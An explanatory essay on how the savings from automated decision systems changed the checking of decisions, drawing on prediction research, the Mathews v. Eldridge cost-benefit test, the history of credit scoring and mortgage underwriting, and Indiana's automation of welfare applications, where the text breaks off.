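# How Cost Savings Lowered the Verification Bar for Automated Decision Systems

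## How decisions are checked and where cost comes in

An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules or a statistical model to make, or largely settle, a decision about a person or case. Lenders adopted the first such systems in the 1950s to score credit applicants, and welfare agencies, police forces and insurers later adopted their own. Much of the appeal was lower cost. A program can settle in a second a claim that might take a caseworker an hour, and the organization that runs the program (the operator) keeps the savings. But the caseworker spent part of that hour checking the claim by reading the pay slip, calling the employer, and noticing when two dates did not match. Some operators dropped that checking when they automated, while others tested the new system more rigorously than anyone had ever tested the staff.

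### Validation, case checks and correction

The verification bar is the total amount of checking that a decision process has to pass, and it consists of validation, case checks and correction. Validation tests the procedure before it is applied to a new case. An agency that handles unemployment benefit, for example, can try out its caseworkers' manual or computer program on several hundred old claims whose right answers it already knows, and repeat the trial every year or so as the mix of claims changes. A case check confirms the facts and result of one decision before the decision takes effect. If a woman writes that she earned $600 a week before she lost her job, someone can telephone the employer and ask about her wages. Correction means finding and reversing wrong decisions after they have taken effect. If the agency wrongly refuses her claim, she can appeal, an auditor can pull her file,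 or a court can order payment.

One kind of checking can only partly replace another. Validation catches recurring faults, such as a rule that misreads part-time hours, and its cost is spread over every claim the agency handles. A telephone call can catch a wrong figure typed by one employer, which validation misses, but the agency pays for each call.

To get a mistake corrected, the person affected has to notice it and have the means to fight it, and few do. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012), a study of American welfare hearings, cites a count of 15 appeals in New York City in 1964, when about 500,000 people there received welfare. Across New York State, hearings rose from 188 that year to 4,233 in 1967, after welfare-rights organizers had made them a central tactic. Caseworkers are unlikely to have become twenty times as careless in three years, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence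 that a system makes few errors.

### The human baseline

An operator that drops a check has lowered the verification bar. Whether its decisions have also become worse depends on the human baseline, which is the accuracy, consistency and cost of the human process that the system replaced. Psychologists have measured that baseline for a large class of predictions and found that experts did not perform well.

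The comparisons go back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better at identifying the men who would succeed and much worse at identifying those who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for every man. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshman grades from an aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both inputs, plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each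 student. They were as accurate as the equation for women but less accurate for men.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected such studies in a 1954 book. He called a prediction clinical when a person weighed the information in their head, and statistical when a formula or table combined it. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a passage in which Meehl counted 16 to 20 comparisons. The formula did as well as the clinician or better in all but one. Meehl later concluded that the exception was a tie, because the original study's statistics were inflated.

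By 1996 there were many more studies comparing formulas with clinicians. Grove and Meehl gathered 136 of them, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy, and counted one method as better only when the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly a hit rate of 60% against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies and the clinician in 8, while the other 64 were too close to call. In most of the studies, the clinician had all the information the formula had and more. Training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which clinicians reliably did better but found none, and the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

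Grove and Meehl remark of the earlier studies that ties between people and formulas could fairly count for the formula, because it generally costs less. That is reasonable provided someone has shown that there is a tie. Meehl was also a party to the dispute, and the margin varies by field. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) puts the average advantage of formulas in the full published analysis at 10%, but notes that people and formulas did about equally well in the three studies of reoffending that tracked accuracy. A well-known later experiment also found that laypeople predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues reproduced that result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants,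 like judges at work, did not get prompt feedback on whether they had been right.

In the best-known test on real official decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used 758,027 New York City bail cases, in which a judge had to release or jail a defendant awaiting trial. They trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the main outcome they counted as crime. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so one of their methods compared lenient judges with strict ones who had similar caseloads. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behavior was known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until it reached the strict judges' jailing rate. In a simulation covering all defendants, the model's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the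 number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

The study also found that strict judges did not concentrate their extra strictness on the riskiest defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judging, notes that a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it kept their general policy without their variation from case to case. The gains are still only simulated, however, and *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes them as reductions available "in principle". The same review reports that later work on the New York data produced results that depend on assumptions about policy preferences, such as how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court.

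Putting a person back in charge of the final decision does not necessarily help, and can add errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

So a process with fewer human checks may well be more accurate. But in every one of these studies, researchers validated the formula by running it on cases with known outcomes and counting the mistakes, so the results don't support using an untested formula. The studies also concern forecasts and diagnoses made from information already on file. A formula that beats a psychiatrist at forecasting parole cannot detect that an employer reported the wrong wages.

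### When a check is worth its price

Whether to pay for a given check is a question that a little algebra makes clearer. Let *v* be the cost of the check, *r* the reduction in the error rate that it brings, and *L* the total loss from one wrong decision, whoever suffers it. Let *s* be the operator's share of the loss, the fraction that falls on the operator and not on other people. One check prevents *r* errors on average, and so saves *r* × *L*. For society as a whole it is worth buying when

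*v* < *r* × *L*

An operator that looks only to its own accounts counts only its own part of the saving, and buys the check when

*v* < *s* × *r* × *L*

Since *s* is normally below one, the operator will skip the check over a range of prices at which society would want it. The rule applies to AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) as well as to older software, such as systems that handle benefit claims.

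An invented example shows how wide the band can be. Suppose that a telephone call to the employer costs $40 of staff time and prevents 18 wrong decisions in every 100 claims, so *r* is 0.18. Each wrong decision does $1,000 of total harm, and the agency bears a tenth of it. The call is then worth $180 to society (0.18 × $1,000) but only $18 to the agency (0.1 × $180), so the agency does not make it. Over 10,000 claims, the agency saves $400,000 in staff time and loses $180,000 to errors, a net gain of $220,000. Claimants and others bear the remaining $1,620,000 of harm from those errors.

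The same rule can justify dropping a check. A check cannot remove more errors than there are, so *r* cannot exceed the error rate without the check. If a validated program gets only 2 claims in 100 wrong, even a perfect check is worth at most $20 a claim to society, so a $40 call is a waste of money. But an agency that has never validated its program does not know whether the check is worth its cost.

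Much therefore depends on *s*, the agency's share of the loss, which is not fixed. In the example, the agency would make the call if its share rose above about 22%. Successful appeals, back payments, damages and bad publicity raise the share, and claimants who give up lower it. The share also depends on the type of mistake. An agency that pays an ineligible person loses its own money, but when it refuses an eligible person, most of the harm falls on that person. Such an agency is likely to check more carefully for overpayments than for wrongful refusals, even if nobody there means any harm. The rule is a simplification, because officials also have legal duties and consciences, and some losses, such as a lost home, are hard to express in dollars.

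Cheaper processing also lets an agency pursue cases it would otherwise have left alone, an effect that comparisons of accuracy tend to miss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that recovering a $150 overpayment takes $200 of staff time, so the agency leaves the case alone. Once a program brings the cost down to $5, every case of this kind is worth opening. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients, drew on such a backlog of unreviewed cases. For people in a backlog, the program should be compared with no decision at all, because no caseworker would have reached them. A program that errs in 5% of 100,000 cases wrongs 5,000 people, while staff who err in 10% of the 10,000 cases they have time for wrong 1,000. Handling more cases can also benefit people, as when software makes it worthwhile to pay out small refunds that nobody had time to work out.

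### Mathews v. Eldridge

American constitutional law has its own version of the first inequality. The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat many public benefits as property for this purpose. The leading case on how much process, and so how much checking, is due is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. It considered his written reply and stopped the benefits that July. He could have asked the agency to reconsider, and after that he could have had a hearing before a judge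 within the Social Security Administration, with full back pay if he won. But the decision after a hearing usually came more than a year after the last payment. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had granted welfare recipients a hearing before their benefits were cut off. Eldridge sued for the same right, which would have made the hearing a case check instead of a means of correction.

The justices ruled against him six to two. Justice Powell's opinion told courts to weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of wrongful loss under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the fiscal and administrative burden. These three factors correspond fairly closely to *L*, *r* and *v*. Nothing in the test corresponds to *s*, so a judge who applies it has to count the claimant's loss in full, however little of it the agency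 would bear.

On the first point, the majority thought a disabled worker was likely to be less desperate than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. On the second, it reasoned that doctors' written reports settle most of these cases, that a hearing would add little, and that procedures should be designed for typical cases rather than rare exceptions. The majority counted cost in the government's favor, though it said that cost alone is "not a controlling weight". It added that money spent on protecting people who turn out to be ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice Brennan, in dissent, called it speculative to assume that the loss would be limited. While Eldridge waited, a lender had foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture had been repossessed, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

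The parties in the case disagreed widely about how often the agency was wrong and what extra hearings would cost. Their estimates of the error rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The higher figure was the share of appealed reconsideration decisions that were reversed. The lower was the share of all benefit denials reversed after the agency had already corrected its own mistakes on reconsideration. The U.S. Supreme Court did not settle on a figure, and said only that the cost would not be insubstantial.

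This looseness contributes to one half of the main objection to the test. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that the Court had concentrated on questions of technique and neglected questions of value. He developed the criticism in a later book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*, and Cass (1986), a review with the same title, sets out the argument. To apply the test seriously, a court needs an enormous amount of information about how procedures work and what people stand to lose, and legislatures may be better placed to get it. The test also treats accuracy as what matters, when accuracy stands in for something else. A person who gets a hearing, can follow the reasons and can answer them has received a form of respect, even if the result would have been the same without it.

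Mashaw proposed basing due process on dignity instead, which Cass considers the least successful part of the book. Cass argues that claims to respect compete and there is no agreed way to weigh them, so judges would have to return to balancing. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the original complaint, which also applies to the cost rule. If being heard has value in itself, a check can be worth making even when *r* is zero.

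The test binds only government, not private lenders or insurers, and how far it applies within government is now somewhat uncertain. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), a case about cars that police seized in connection with crimes, the U.S. Supreme Court majority did not rely on the test. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, would confine it to benefits such as welfare and Social Security. His opinion also cites reports that some police agencies favor small seizures, hoping owners will not contest them when a lawsuit costs more than the property, which amounts to deliberately seeking a low *s*.

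The result of this weighing should also change as technology changes the cost of a check. Parkin gives an example from New York. In 1983 Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three, had her bank account frozen over a debt, although it held only welfare money that state law protected from creditors. She waited four and a half months to get the money back and fell behind on the rent. A federal appeals court applied the *Mathews* test in 1985 and upheld the procedure, in part because debtors with advance warning might hide their assets. At the time, tracing the source of the money in an account would have been a heavy burden on banks. By the early 2000s, benefits arrived by direct deposit with an electronic tag that identified them. One federal judge held in 2002 that the 1985 ruling still governed. Another weighed the question again in 2005 and found that the cost of making banks check for the tag before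 freezing an account was "negligible" compared with the benefit. Parkin represented the account holders in the second case. It ended in 2008, when the state changed its law to keep banks from freezing accounts that held only protected money.

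## Credit scoring and automated mortgage underwriting

Consumer lenders, the first to automate, had an unusually strong reason to check that their formulas worked, because a lender that makes a bad loan and keeps it on its books bears nearly all of the loss. When a lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, however, it gives up only a modest profit and almost never learns of the mistake.

### Lending by judgment

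Before credit scoring, a loan officer read the application, often bought a report from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's payment records), and decided whether to lend. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) calls this judgmental lending. Many lenders set hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and an officer might reject an application that failed one hurdle without considering its strengths. Officers relied on their own experience, so two of them could weigh the same facts differently. But an officer who reviewed a file individually could notice a mistake in the credit report that a formula would not detect.

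*What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the scoring industry, reports that mid-century bankers described a good loan as something they produced after choosing the borrower, by telephoning late payers and rearranging their installments. Few loans failed, and losses at the National City Bank of New York in 1953 were 0.3% of the average balance outstanding. Laws capped the interest on small loans, and staff time was the main expense reducing the margin. A tool for predicting default therefore addressed one of the lender's smaller costs. The low losses don't show that loan officers chose borrowers well, because collectors rescued many loans and nobody tracked the applicants the officers had refused.

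### How a scorecard is built

A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. To build one, an analyst samples a lender's past accounts and sorts them into "goods", which borrowers repaid as agreed, and "bads", on which they defaulted. The analyst decides what counts as bad (such as one missed payment or three months without paying) and how long to wait before calling an account good. A traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 bads. The analyst then looks for facts known at the time of application that separate the two groups. A typical scorecard uses eight to fifteen of these facts.

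Suppose that an invented lender samples 1,500 goods and 1,500 bads and finds three useful facts.

| Fact on the application | Goods | Bads | Odds, good to bad | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 1,000 | 500 | 2 to 1 | 40 |
| Rents | 500 | 1,000 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Never paid late | 1,200 | 300 | 4 to 1 | 80 |
| Has paid late | 300 | 1,200 | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| Two years or more in job | 1,000 | 500 | 2 to 1 | 40 |
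| Less than two years in job | 500 | 1,000 | 1 to 2 | 0 |

The analyst awards 20 points for each doubling of the odds. Owners have four times the odds of renters, which is two doublings, so owning is worth 40 points. A clean payment record multiplies the odds by sixteen, or four doublings, and earns 80. Among real applicants, goods are much more common than in this sample. If there are ten for every bad, an applicant with a total score of *S* has odds of repaying of

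10 × 2^((*S* − 80) / 20) to 1

A renter with a new job and a clean record and a homeowner with a steady job and a history of late payments both score 80. The formula puts the odds of repayment at 10 to 1 for each, but a lender that required applicants to pass each test separately might have rejected one of them for failing a single test.

Managers then choose a cutoff. If the lender earns $60 on a good account and loses $900 on a bad one, it needs 15 good accounts for every bad one to break even. Applicants at 80 points fall short of that ratio and those at 120, with odds of 40 to 1, exceed it, so managers set the cutoff at 120. Out of 1,100 applicants, of whom 1,000 would repay, the lender accepts about 711 who would repay and 11 who would not, and makes roughly $33,000. It would have lost $30,000 if it had accepted everyone. It also refuses 289 people who would have repaid, about three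 quarters of everyone it turns down.

These figures assume that the three facts are unrelated. But homeowners tend to have been in their jobs longer, so separate points for each would count the same thing twice. Analysts usually avoid this with logistic regression, which estimates all the weights together from the logarithm of the odds.

To validate the card, the analyst scores accounts held back from the original sample. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the share of bads and the share of goods at or below any score. In the example, 89% of bads and 29% of goods score 80 or less, a gap of 60 points. The statistic ranges from 0, when the score does not separate bads from goods at all, to 100, when it separates them completely. Analysts drop facts that don't help predict which held-back accounts go bad, and typically re-estimate a general-purpose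 model every couple of years.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

This validation has a gap because every account in the sample, including those held back for testing, belongs to someone the lender accepted. If the old loan officers lent only to renters whose employers they knew and trusted, those renters will have repaid better than renters in general, and the scorecard will penalize renting too little. The test won't reveal this error because the held-back accounts come from the same hand-picked group.

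Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. A simple version assigns them the default rate of accepted applicants with the same score, but the lender doesn't know whether the two groups behave alike. Rona-Tas reviews the attempts in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* and concludes that there has been "no real solution". A lender could accept everyone for a while and observe who defaults, but this is expensive, and people who apply when there is no screening differ from those who apply expecting it. A lender that applies one cutoff everywhere also can't compare lenient officers with strict ones, as the bail researchers in the previous section could with judges.

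Within a year or two, a lender will see the losses from a scorecard that is too lenient, but its accounts won't show the creditworthy applicants rejected by one that is too harsh. Loan officers' wrongful refusals didn't show up either, but a single scoring rule repeats the same mistake at every branch.

### Selling the scorecard

William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers in California, founded Fair, Isaac & Company in 1956 with about $2,400. According to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), they wrote to fifty of the country's largest lenders to explain credit scoring and got one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. Fair and Isaac installed American Investment's first scorecards in 1958 and had a system for its 800 offices by 1960. Clerks at the counter could add but not easily multiply, so the scorecards used only addition. They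 were slow to build. Analysts photographed loan files page by page, and housewives paid a few cents a file coded the handwriting for punch cards. The company told customers that a model was valid only for the lender and the type of loan it came from.

Fair, Isaac mainly claimed that scoring predicted better than loan officers did, but losses were already so low that many lenders were not persuaded. A scorecard cost about $32,000 in the mid-1970s. To make the price easier to justify, the company rearranged the card so that a clerk added up the points from the application first. The clerk decided immediately if the subtotal was very high or very low, and bought a credit report only if it fell in between. At $1.25 a report, a lender had to skip 25,600 reports to recover the cost of the scorecard.

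Here a lender did drop a case check to save money, but the clerk skipped the report only where it was unlikely to change the decision. A report would have prevented almost no errors in those cases, so it wasn't worth $1.25. The lender could identify those cases because it had a tested model.

A later cost-saving measure went further. In the 1980s Fair, Isaac began to build scorecards from credit-bureau data alone, at first for one bank at a time. Banks that bought data from several bureaus did not want to pay for several scorecards, and the company reluctantly agreed to build generic models that any lender could use. The first widely available ones appeared in 1987. By 1991 the company had a model at each of the three national bureaus, producing what are known as FICO scores, which were scaled so that a given score meant the same risk at all three.

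A generic score cost far less than a custom model, and even a new lender with no records of its own could buy one. But the generic model was not fitted to the lender's own customers, a step that Fair, Isaac had until then treated as essential to quality. It did draw on a far larger sample than one lender's files, and a lender could still compare the scores with its own results. Generic scores therefore lowered the verification bar only when lenders skipped that comparison.

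### The soundness test in Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress soon added race, age and other grounds. Age was awkward, because it helps to predict repayment. Regulation B, which implements the act, allows a lender to score age only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The text, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), sets four conditions:

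- The data must come from creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- The purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, which include "minimizing bad debt losses and operating expenses".
- The developer must build and validate the system by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as needed to keep it predictive.

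Even a scoring system that meets all four criteria may not count age against applicants aged 62 or older. Any other method of evaluating applicants counts as judgmental, and a lender using one may consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness. Lenders do not have to show that a loan officer's judgment predicts anything. The law therefore imposed a test of accuracy on scoring, the cheaper method, but not on the more expensive judgmental one, which is the opposite of what one would expect if savings had simply lowered the standard of verification.

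The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the rule for most lenders. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, sets no fixed interval for revalidation, but it requires a lender to validate a purchased system on its own data once it has enough, for example by checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores. This requirement does not apply to systems that ignore age, including credit-bureau scores, as BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* explains to lenders. A company that found validation burdensome could therefore avoid the requirement by leaving age out of its system.

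The act also encouraged scoring indirectly. In 1976 a magazine of the American Bankers Association told banks that made many consumer loans to start scoring "fast, and well", because a bank accused of discrimination would have to justify its decisions and a formula was easier to defend than an officer's impressions. Poon notes that two years earlier the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had recommended that lenders assess each applicant individually and not use statistical findings at all.

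### The Federal Reserve's evidence

In its study, which Congress ordered in 2003, the Federal Reserve Board treated scoring as a gain in efficiency that a lender could use to make better decisions, lower its costs, or do some of each. A lender might even take all of the gain as savings "and tolerate a decrease in accuracy". Theory alone could not show which option lenders had chosen.

The most concrete evidence on accuracy came from a controlled experiment at a large credit card issuer. Scoring approved 15% more applicants than the issuer's judgmental method, and after two years the default rate was 11% lower. If the old method had approved 1,000 people and 50 had defaulted, scoring would have approved 1,150, of whom about 51 defaulted. Fair, Isaac itself estimated that lenders who switched to scoring commonly cut credit losses by 20 to 30%, or accepted 20 to 30% more applicants at the same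 loss rate.

Less evidence was published than such figures suggest. Lenders treated their own comparisons as trade secrets, and much of what was published came from the company selling the product. The Federal Reserve cites a 1979 article by Chandler and Coffman in favor of scoring, but Rona-Tas quotes their admission in the same article that nobody had yet reported a study comparing how well scoring and human judgment predicted creditworthiness. Of the 136 comparisons of people and formulas described in the previous section, only five concerned economic matters. The formula did better in four of these, but by more than a marginal amount in only two. Scoring was probably more accurate, given the card experiment and the wider research on prediction, but how much more is uncertain. Nearly all the tests compared a formula alone with judgment alone, without testing the two together.

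With scoring, most card issuers could decide on an application in under a minute, while the fastest manual systems took five minutes. For mortgages, one estimate put the saving from automated underwriting at up to half the cost of originating a loan, or about $1,500. Another study found that underwriting expenses fell by 27% when lenders scored a larger proportion of their loans.

The Federal Reserve studied who gained access to credit between 1983 and 2004 using the Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of American families' debts conducted every three years. Ownership of general-purpose credit cards rose by at least 25 percentage points in every racial and ethnic group. There was very little evidence that scoring had especially helped groups that used to borrow less, and some gaps widened after adjustment for income, age and marital status. The survey records how much people borrow, not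 what lenders would have offered them, and it began after many lenders had adopted scoring. Deregulation and cheaper computing also expanded credit in the same years, so the survey can't isolate the effect of scoring.

A lender's choice of scoring model could matter a good deal to poorer applicants. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, Collins, Harvey and Nigro studied 2,266 applications for home improvement loans at one bank in 1996. The bank's refusal rate was 23 percentage points higher for lower-income applicants than for higher-income ones. At the same overall refusal rate, the gap would have been 11 points using bureau scores alone and more than 30 using only the bank's custom scorecard. The study has no repayment data, so the custom scorecard may have been more accurate or merely harsher on poorer applicants. According to the paper, outsiders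 had given such in-house models little scrutiny.

### Automated mortgage underwriting

Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring late, beginning around 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac endorsed credit scores and introduced their automated underwriting programs, Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector respectively. The two federally chartered companies buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities. Each program combined the applicant's credit record with income, debts and the property's value, and showed the lender whether the company would buy the loan and on what terms. In the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a collection of statements from supporters and critics, Freddie Mac says that credit reviews, once slow, now took minutes and that loan approval took days instead of weeks.

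The companies tested the approach. A Freddie Mac analysis found that generic credit scores strongly predicted mortgage default. Another found that scoring did better than underwriters' judgment on a pool of loans in one of Freddie Mac's affordable-lending programs. Given the same applications, automated review also approved more than manual review did.

Part of the saving came from reduced paperwork. Freddie Mac asked for extra documents on loans that Loan Prospector rated as riskier, so borrowers with strong files had to provide fewer. One of its sample instructions told the lender to use the income the borrower stated and to obtain a recent pay stub to verify employment. The logic is the same as for skipping the credit report, since confirming the income of someone very likely to repay prevents few defaults. But the model's data came largely from loans made when lenders confirmed incomes.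 Once borrowers and brokers learn that nobody will check, more of them will overstate income, and the old relationship between score and default may no longer hold. An income check can therefore become more valuable after lenders drop it.

Lenders also used scores on loans that the scores had not been built for. Peter McCorkell, then Fair, Isaac's general counsel, wrote in the same collection that the scores most common in mortgage lending "were not designed specifically to assess mortgage risk", and that some lenders relied on them too much. A FICO score estimates the chance of serious delinquency on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, pointed out that most mortgage defaults come several years into the loan, often after a divorce or job loss.

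Correcting errors also became harder. Underwriters had been able to disregard a wrong entry in a credit report if they believed the applicant's explanation, but a credit score would not change until the bureau corrected its record. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders that they could ignore a score based on wrong data if they documented the case well enough to satisfy the loan's eventual buyer. McCorkell acknowledged that many lenders did not make the effort, and Bradford added that it was quicker to move such an applicant to a more expensive loan. This saved the lender an hour's work but left the applicant paying a higher interest rate because of the error.

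### Scores and the losses of 2007 and 2008

After American house prices began to fall in 2006, borrowers defaulted in numbers that few lenders or investors had planned for. The worst losses were on subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, and on loans with little documentation. Investment banks had packaged many of these loans outside Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems, but both companies also lost heavily, and the government took control of them in 2008.

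Scoring models played a limited part in this. Collins and colleagues explain that a credit score ranks borrowers by risk but does not predict the absolute level of risk. If house prices fall and the odds of repayment at a given score drop from 40 to 1 to 10 to 1, the ranking may still be right even though lending at that score loses money. A lender can ordinarily sell the house when a borrower stops paying, so much of its risk depends on the housing market rather than the borrower's habits. A loan officer in 2005 could not have predicted the fall in prices from an application either. Around 2000, mortgage brokers in California were blaming FICO scores for keeping buyers out of a rising market.

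The sale of loans explains more, because it changed who lost money when a lender skipped a check. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to confirm the borrower's income, but one that sells the loan passes on most of any loss. Like the benefit agency in the previous section's example, it may skip a check that is well worth its cost overall. Sellers did not always escape the loss, since buyers could make them take back loans with faulty paperwork, and Freddie Mac required lenders to share the risk on weaker loans. But a lender's promise to take back loans was worth little if it went bankrupt, as many subprime lenders did in 2007.

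The Federal Reserve Board considered it a benefit that credit scoring made loans easier to sell, because a standard number let distant buyers see how risky a loan was. Scoring thus helped create a market in which the company that decided whether to check a borrower's income no longer lost much if the income was false. Falling house prices and high debts would have caused large losses even if lenders had confirmed every income, though it is hard to say how large.

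The first four decades of credit scoring mostly contradict the claim that cost savings lowered the verification bar. Lenders adopted a cheaper method, but they tested it more than they had ever tested loan officers, and they lost their own money when it failed. The claim fits mortgage lending after 1995 much better. Lenders saved money by verifying less information and correcting fewer errors, and they relied on a score outside the conditions in which analysts had validated it. Even then, the savings did the most damage where lenders could pass the losses to someone else.

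### Rules in 2025 and 2026

Lenders have since automated home valuation as well. An automated valuation model estimates a home's price from sales records and property data, often in place of an appraiser's visit. Since October 1, 2025, a joint rule from six federal agencies has required mortgage lenders and companies that package loans to have quality controls for these models, including tests on random samples, safeguards against manipulated data and conflicts of interest, and compliance with discrimination law. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so each company decides how accurate its estimates must be.

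Regulation B has no separate soundness test for machine-learned credit models, which learn combinations of many variables instead of adding up points. The four conditions of the 1970s approach still apply only to models that score age. A lender must also be able to give a refused applicant specific reasons, which is simple with a table of points but harder with a model that combines hundreds of variables.

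A final rule published in April 2026 also eliminated the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The regulation had referred to the test since 1977. Under it, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it fell much more heavily on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice as relevant to creditworthiness, and the applicant could answer that a less harmful alternative would work as well. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The bureau says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorized the test. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity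 Act Protections* disputes this, citing fifty years of contrary authority, and connects the change to a 2025 executive order against such tests throughout the government.

The effects test no longer applies under the federal credit act, though cost savings did not drive that change. The test gave lenders a reason to check whether another model would refuse fewer people who would have repaid. These are the errors lenders otherwise have least reason to look for. They will still validate a model against defaults, because they lose money on them.

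## Indiana's automated welfare applications

Welfare agencies, which lose little when they wrongly refuse an applicant, automated later than lenders. Between 2007 and 2009, Indiana replaced county caseworkers with call centers, online forms and scanned documents in about two-thirds of its counties. The other third kept the old process, so economists could later measure the effects of the change.

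### Caseworkers before 2007

Like other states, Indiana runs three large programs for poor residents, mostly with federal money. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) pays for groceries, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) gives cash to families with children, and Medicaid pays medical bills. Applicants list everyone in the household and every source of income, supply proof, and usually have an interview. Recipients repeat much of this at each renewal.

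*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes the old process, in which each family had a caseworker in the county office who met them face to face and guided them through the whole application. A caseworker who noticed that a pay slip was missing could ask for it before anyone decided the case. This check could expose a false claim, but it could also keep a valid claim from being denied over a mistake.

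Indiana's caseworker system had faults before automation. Governor Mitch Daniels called it the worst in America. One caseworker had colluded with members of a church to take $62,000 in benefits, and state analysts counted more than two million unnecessary trips to welfare offices a year. But Indiana's SNAP error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and lower than those of neighboring Ohio and Michigan.

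### The IBM contract

In December 2006 Daniels signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM. Residents would apply online or by telephone and send in their documents for scanning. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors. Software put tasks from all over the state into a queue, and whoever was free took the next one. State employees still made the final decision on eligibility, so the software was mainly used to manage the work.

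*Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (Indiana governor's office, 2006) put the total cost at $1.6 billion over ten years, compared with $2.1 billion if the state modernized the system itself. The office expected further savings from fewer errors and less fraud but had not tried to estimate them. A month later, in *Governor signs contract to modernize state eligibility system* (Indiana governor's office, 2006), Daniels promised taxpayers "a billion dollars of savings", about twice the amount the state had calculated. The calculated savings came to $50 million a year, or roughly $40 for each of the 1.2 million residents receiving benefits in 2009. A family of four wrongly cut off from TANF could lose up to $346 a month.

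The contract set stricter accuracy standards than the existing ones, but they were to take effect only once the new system was running in all 92 counties, which never happened. According to Vaidik's (2014) opinion for the Indiana Court of Appeals in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, IBM would owe $150,000 to $350,000 for missing a major rollout deadline, but only $500 to $5,000 for missing a performance indicator such as processing applications on time. These indicators were also originally meant to wait for the full rollout, but the state and IBM later agreed to start eleven of them in September 2008. IBM was also to pay half of certain federal penalties, again only after the full rollout. Until then, it bore almost none of the loss from a wrong decision.

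### A pilot that did not stop the rollout

Three federal agencies reviewed the plan for more than two months before Daniels signed. The state also promised to complete each phase successfully before starting the next. The rollout began in October 2007 in 12 mostly rural counties, where a state team monitored the call centers and document processing.

From the start, callers could not get through and applications were processed late. Mitch Roob, who headed the welfare agency, told IBM it was "perhaps the worst performance I have ever seen in a call center". The state still approved 27 more counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May. When the first performance indicators took effect that September, the system was already in all 59 counties that would ever get it.

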